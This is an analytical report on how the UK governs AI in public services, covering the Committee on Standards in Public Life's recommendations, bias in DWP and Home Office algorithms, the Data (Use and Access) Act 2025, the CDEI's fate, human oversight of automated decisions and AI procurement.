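The Home Office backed down before the hearing, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reported. It stopped using the tool in August 2020 and promised equality impact assessments for the replacement, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020). The committee's warning was justified, but the case set no precedent because no court ruled on it.

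The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a harder case because it did test for bias. In 2023 it told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that it rigorously tested and monitored its AI models for bias and did not let AI replace human judgement in denying payments. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal DWP analysis had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom one model selected for investigation. The model flagged possible fraud in requests for advances of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP had not yet tested it for bias by race or sex.

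The DWP may be able to justify some of the disparities, so they do not prove that it broke the law. It had also done more than South Wales Police by looking for them. But the public learned of the results only because campaigners used the Freedom of Information Act. The DWP says that a person makes the final decision, but an investigation can delay a payment or cause distress even if that person finds nothing wrong.

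### The law in 2025 and 2026

The committee said that government should be open to rewriting discrimination law if the existing law could not deal with proxies or with discrimination that nobody notices. The law's basic tests have not changed. The EHRC's new statutory code, *Equality Act 2010* (2026), was due to take effect on 5 August 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2026). Courts must consider the code where relevant. It explains the law on discrimination in services and public functions but does not cover the equality duty.

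Data protection law has changed more. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office described the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as moving automated decisions "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity, but a postcode would not normally count as sensitive, even where it is a good proxy for ethnicity. A right of challenge helps people who can see that the decision in their own case is wrong, but it is less useful against bias, which often becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of cases.

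## Who should regulate AI, and what public bodies and suppliers must do

Few claimants can compare thousands of cases, so a public body has to do it for them. The Committee on Standards in Public Life heard several views on which body that should be. Three months before the committee reported, Lord Sales gave a lecture as a Supreme Court justice, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019). He argued that legal rights are not enough when people know too little about a system to use those rights, and that software applies its rules rigidly, with no room for mercy or unforeseen circumstances. He therefore wanted systems to be scrutinised at the design stage and reviewed regularly once in use. Scottish Legal News reported in *Lord Sales calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* that he proposed an expert commission, which the committee understood as an independent regulator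 staffed by technical experts, lawyers and ethicists.

Emma Carmel, a social policy academic, suggested a body like the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics. On that model, a public body might need a licence before using some kinds of AI.

The committee rejected both ideas. Most contributors thought a single AI regulator impractical because the risks differ so much between places such as hospitals and benefits offices, and because it would overlap with regulators already dealing with AI in their own fields. (A government ethics regulator had also reassured few people in the Deltapoll survey.) The objection about differing risks is the better one, because judging a cancer scanner takes different knowledge from judging a fraud detector, whereas the overlap objection is fairly weak, since Parliament can draw boundaries between regulators.

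But evidence gathered by the Committee on Standards in Public Life suggests that this approach works best in the sectors that need it least. Doctors were confident about AI because medicine already has clinical trials, reporting standards and a system for testing new technology. Policing had no clear process for evaluating or buying AI tools, and the committee thought policing was much more typical of the public sector. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* makes the related criticism that no regulator has the specific job of monitoring public sector AI and that some uses fall outside every regulator's remit. If a council buys software to pick out suspicious benefit claims, the ICO can examine its use of personal data and the EHRC can look for discrimination, but neither has the job of deciding whether the council should use the tool.

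To address this problem, the committee used the other half of recommendation 4 to propose a "regulatory assurance body", which would find gaps in regulation and advise regulators and government but not regulate anyone itself. It thought the CDEI, which the government had set up in 2018, could do the job once ministers had clarified its purpose and made it independent by statute. *No AI Regulator*, Kazim and Koshiyama's short commentary on the committee's recommendations, takes its title from the first half of the recommendation. The assurance body mattered at least as much, because without a strong central adviser regulators would mostly have to manage by themselves.

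### What became of the CDEI

In November 2020 the committee asked regulators how they were adapting. Most had barely started, and some said they lacked money and expertise.

In its 2021 reply, the UK government did not decide the CDEI's legal status, on which it had just consulted. It pointed instead to a forum in which the competition, data protection and communications regulators worked together, to planned training, and to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations that would look for gaps. These arrangements were sensible, but a working group made up largely of regulators is not well placed to point out what its own members have missed.

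The white paper of March 2023 kept the sector-by-sector approach. Existing regulators were to apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability), and a new central function inside government would monitor risks and help the regulators coordinate. In February 2024 ministers renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology told the committee that the unit's main role was to develop tools for responsible adoption, and that the assurance role "sits with the other central functions". The committee had wanted an adviser free of political interference, but the CDEI never got statutory independence, so advice on gaps in regulation would come from within a government that was also promoting AI.

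In its progress report, the Committee on Standards in Public Life described government policy as "aligned" with recommendation 4, including the part about a regulatory assurance body. The department had claimed alignment only with the advice to rely on existing regulators.

Regulators were less satisfied. Of the 25 that answered the committee's 2023 survey, all but three had made or were considering changes because of AI. One of the three, the Office of Rail and Road, blamed a lack of in-house skills and of contacts in government who could help. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, wanted a joint advisory group, while the Nursing and Midwifery Council wanted a shared team of AI experts. The Office for Statistics Regulation said a regulatory assurance body would help. The Food Standards Agency called the existing guidance "crowded, inconsistent" and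 of limited practical use.

Ministers announced £10 million in February 2024 to improve regulators' skills. Shared equally among the 49 regulators the committee had written to, that would be about £200,000 each, enough to employ perhaps two or three specialists for a year.

Some regulators could already do much to regulate AI with their ordinary powers. The Care Quality Commission could make it a condition of registration that a doctor reviewed diagnostic images after software had analysed them, and the ICO could carry out compulsory audits. Most other regulators relied on codes of conduct and professional standards that did not deal specifically with AI.

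### The argument over legislation

Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, thought a sector-led approach could produce rules suited to each field, but worried that ministers' enthusiasm for innovation would weaken the checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found significant gaps in the existing network of regulators and called for clearer rights and new institutions.

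Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed one such institution in a private member's bill in November 2023. His AI Authority would have checked that regulators were taking account of AI and looked for gaps between their responsibilities, a role close to the one the committee had wanted for the CDEI. The bill passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. He introduced it again in March 2025.

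The new Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had not done so a year later, when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposed a regulator for those models. Such a law might make the models behind government chatbots safer, but it would do little about a council's fraud-scoring tool, which can harm people even if it is not powerful. In November 2025, Lord Sales told government lawyers about the challenges that automated decisions pose for administrative law, according to Leiu in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*.

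### Evans's view and his declared interests

In his Lords speech of May 2022, Evans preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in most areas because he expected it to become a normal part of how every industry runs. He began by declaring that he advised two companies that use AI: Luminance, which makes software for lawyers, and Darktrace, a cyber security company.

Darktrace (2013) announced on 16 September that Lord Evans had joined its advisory board, five years before he became the committee's chair. Luminance (2019) had mentioned him as head of its security advisory board by 19 September, six months into the AI review, though he may have started earlier. While the review was under way, he also joined the advisory board of Quantexa, a data analysis company. LondonLovesBusiness' *Ex MI5 chief Lord Jonathan Evans joins Quantexa* (2019) reported this on 5 December, two months before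 the committee published its report. The Canary, a left-wing news site, pointed out in October 2020 that all three companies appeared in his register of interests.

Companies that sell AI might well prefer several existing regulators to a new one that could license their products, so these roles were worth declaring. There is no sign that the roles shaped the report. Most contributors opposed a single regulator, the other members agreed, and the committee's proposals on procurement would have given suppliers more work. Evans has continued to advise technology companies. *Lord Evans of Weardale*, Consolidate's copy of his register entries, lists a role from February 2026 advising the software company Lockhouse Systems on risk and ethics.

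### Who answers for a decision

Regulators see only a small share of what public bodies do, so most of the responsibility stays with the bodies themselves. A bad result may have several causes, such as poor data, a design fault and an official who missed the error. The barrister Jacob Turner warned the committee that as AI acts more independently, its decisions become harder to trace to a person, which could leave nobody legally liable. Most experts rejected the theoretical solution of making the AI system a legal person, like a company.

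The committee thought that senior leaders should answer for an AI system because they choose to adopt it. They also decide whether staff get proper training, whether anyone checks the data and whether officials can overrule the software. The committee said that the government's ethics guide, at nearly 100 pages, was too technical for the leaders of a typical council or police force. Holding leaders responsible still seems right, because those who cannot follow the guide can fairly be blamed for buying a system they do not understand.

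Officials, in the committee's view, should keep some involvement in every automated decision. Contributors described several levels, from least to most human responsibility:

- Monitoring and evaluation: the software decides, and officials check how well it is working overall.
- Human in the loop: the software works more or less by itself, but an official can see how it weighs different factors and can intervene.
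- Human-AI partnership: people and software reach the result together, with human control at every stage from design to use.
- Decision support: the software makes a recommendation and a person decides, as when a doctor considers a program's opinion that a mole is malignant.

The committee left senior leaders to decide what to automate and suggested that the decision should depend on the risk. For example, a council could automate text reminders about council tax, but nobody should automate parole decisions.

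This scale measures who has formal authority, which can differ from who has real influence. A benefits officer who has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each and will probably accept nearly all of them, even if the council describes its software as decision support. The committee recognised this danger and, in recommendation 11, asked public bodies to document who is responsible and to make sure that operators can exercise their responsibility "in a meaningful way".

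### Rubber-stamping and the new law

Article 22 of the GDPR gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a "solely" automated decision that had legal or similarly significant effects. Some legal experts told the committee that the word "solely" made the right nearly useless, because an official could glance at each result and click "accept", and the decision would no longer be solely automated. Data protection experts suggested changing the wording to "solely or predominantly".

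The committee considered the existing law adequate because the ICO had said in guidance that token involvement does not count. A reviewer must weigh the recommendation and have the authority to reject it. European data protection regulators took the same view. As with the right to an explanation, the committee was relying on guidance for something the law did not clearly say.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The test largely answers the objection about people rubber-stamping automated decisions, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

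The same Act weakened the protection. Previously a council needed a law authorising the automated decision, the person's explicit consent, or a contract with them. Now it can generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them comment and contest the result, and lets them have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, which could matter a good deal for benefits because many claims include health information.

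Neither version does much for people when software advises an official who really makes the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already warned in 2023 that the safeguards for AI-assisted decisions did not protect people properly. The committee went further than the law in recommendation 14, which says providers must always tell people how to appeal against "automated and AI-assisted decisions". It wanted people to appeal through existing routes, such as tribunals, ombudsmen and judicial review. Those routes work for someone whose claim the council has refused, but they are less help to someone the software has picked out for investigation, because there is usually no decision yet to appeal against.

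### Principles and procurement

In recommendation 1, the committee asked the government to say which ethical principles applied to public sector AI. Three sets were in use, from the government's AI guide, the OECD and the Data Ethics Framework. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had warned of "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose principles that justify what they already do. The committee also wanted the AI guide to be easier to use. In 2021 the government agreed that the number of principles might cause confusion and published a web page listing the various documents. It then added two more sets, with five principles in the 2023 white paper and ten in the AI Playbook of February 2025.

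Contracts matter more than principles because most public bodies buy their AI from outside suppliers. Officials and companies told the committee that tenders and contracts rarely mentioned ethics. "Ethical standards are definitely not part of the procurement process," said Ian O'Gara of the consultancy Accenture. In recommendation 5, the committee said government should use its buying power to change this. A council buying benefits software, for example, could score bids partly on ethical standards, then write those standards into the contract. Marion Oswald, a legal academic, thought contracts should also give public bodies the right to examine the tool, so that a supplier could not later refuse by citing commercial confidentiality.

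Recommendation 6 was addressed to the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing agency. Its Digital Marketplace handled about a quarter of the public sector's spending on common technology, yet suppliers only had to fill in a tick-box form with no questions about standards. The committee wanted practical tools, such as a way to search for products by how explainable they are.

The government published guidelines on buying AI in June 2020, and later that year the agency launched a separate AI marketplace with a minimum ethical standard for suppliers. This was an improvement, but the standard does not help a council choose between two suppliers that both meet it. The agency's reply to the committee in November 2023, published with that of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, includes a remark that helping buyers find suitable products "has not been done". The wording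 suggests that the committee's own staff added this remark, which the committee left out of its progress report.

Evans told the Lords in 2022 that he was not sure the government was using its spending power as well as it should. In February 2024 ministers promised a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI, called AI Management Essentials, and said they would consult on making it compulsory for public contracts. The draft published late that year was a self-assessment tool. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires buyers to consider public benefit and to act with integrity, but contains no specific rules for AI. Separate Cabinet Office guidance suggests questions buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI. A council can therefore score bidders on ethics in 2026, but none of these measures requires it to.

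Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, doubts that public buyers can steer the industry. He points out that AI companies would largely set the standards and measurements buyers use to judge them, so even an independent audit could favour the seller. This is a serious problem for recommendation 5, especially for a small council with no data scientists, but less so for central government, which buys enough to insist on its own tests.

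### What a council would have to do

The remaining recommendations are for the organisations that provide services. For a council buying a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims, they would mean roughly this:

| Recommendation | What the council would do |
|---|---|
| 9. Design review | Work out before launch how the tool could harm claimants, change the design to reduce the risk, and repeat the review after any substantial change |
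| 11. Responsibility | Record who approved the tool, who manages it and who checks the flagged claims, and let the checkers reject a flag |
| 12. Monitoring | Count the errors, compare results for different groups and decide what error rate is acceptable |
| 13. Oversight | Have senior leaders examine the whole process, with independent scrutiny if the risk is high |
| 14. Appeal | Tell claimants how to challenge a decision in which the tool played a part |
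| 15. Training | Train staff before launch and keep training them as the tool changes |

Design review is the most demanding of these if the council takes it seriously. The committee said some projects should stop before launch even after a public body has spent a lot of money on them.

Monitoring is harder than it sounds because "error rate" can mean different things. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 90 of those, but also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 495 people. The tool is right about 95% of all the claims, a level of accuracy that reassured 54% of Deltapoll's respondents, but 85% of the 585 people it flags have done nothing wrong. The committee reported a similarly ambiguous claim that police facial recognition at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival was "wrong 98% of the time". That figure was the share of alerts that were false,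 not the share of all faces that the software misread.

On oversight, the committee recommended only that providers let others scrutinise their systems properly. But in the discussion before that recommendation, it said that public bodies should act on anything an independent oversight body recommends. This would stop a council from setting up an ethics committee and ignoring it, but it is hard to reconcile with holding senior leaders accountable for the system. If the ethics committee tells the council to keep a tool that later proves harmful, it is unclear who should take the blame. It would probably have been better to require public bodies to publish their reasons for rejecting advice.

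### What public bodies reported

The main evidence on these recommendations comes from the committee's 2023 survey of public bodies. The committee wrote to 31 bodies and received 13 replies, one of them a nil return. The respondents included only two councils, Birmingham and Cornwall, and two police forces. NHS England did not reply.

Many of the answers described boards, frameworks and plans. The Ministry of Defence had an ethics panel, the Department for Work and Pensions was compiling a list of its AI systems, and the tax authority, HMRC, said it always kept a person involved in compliance cases. Kent Police said it had not yet introduced AI but was developing a model to predict which crimes officers were most likely to solve. The model's predictions could affect which victims get an investigation, so a project like this needs an early design review.

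The committee also asked how people could challenge decisions. In the answers it summarised, departments mentioned data protection law, privacy notices and human involvement, but none explained how a claimant or taxpayer would appeal.

Self-reports like these show what organisations wanted the committee to know. Those with little to report may have been less likely to answer, and nobody checked the replies. The summary of the regulators' answers contains at least one statement that can hardly be right. It describes most of them as members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which had only four. The Ministry of Justice gave a more useful answer, reporting that government auditors had found good practice in its data ethics and risk assessment but had told it to do more work on its AI strategy and risk management.
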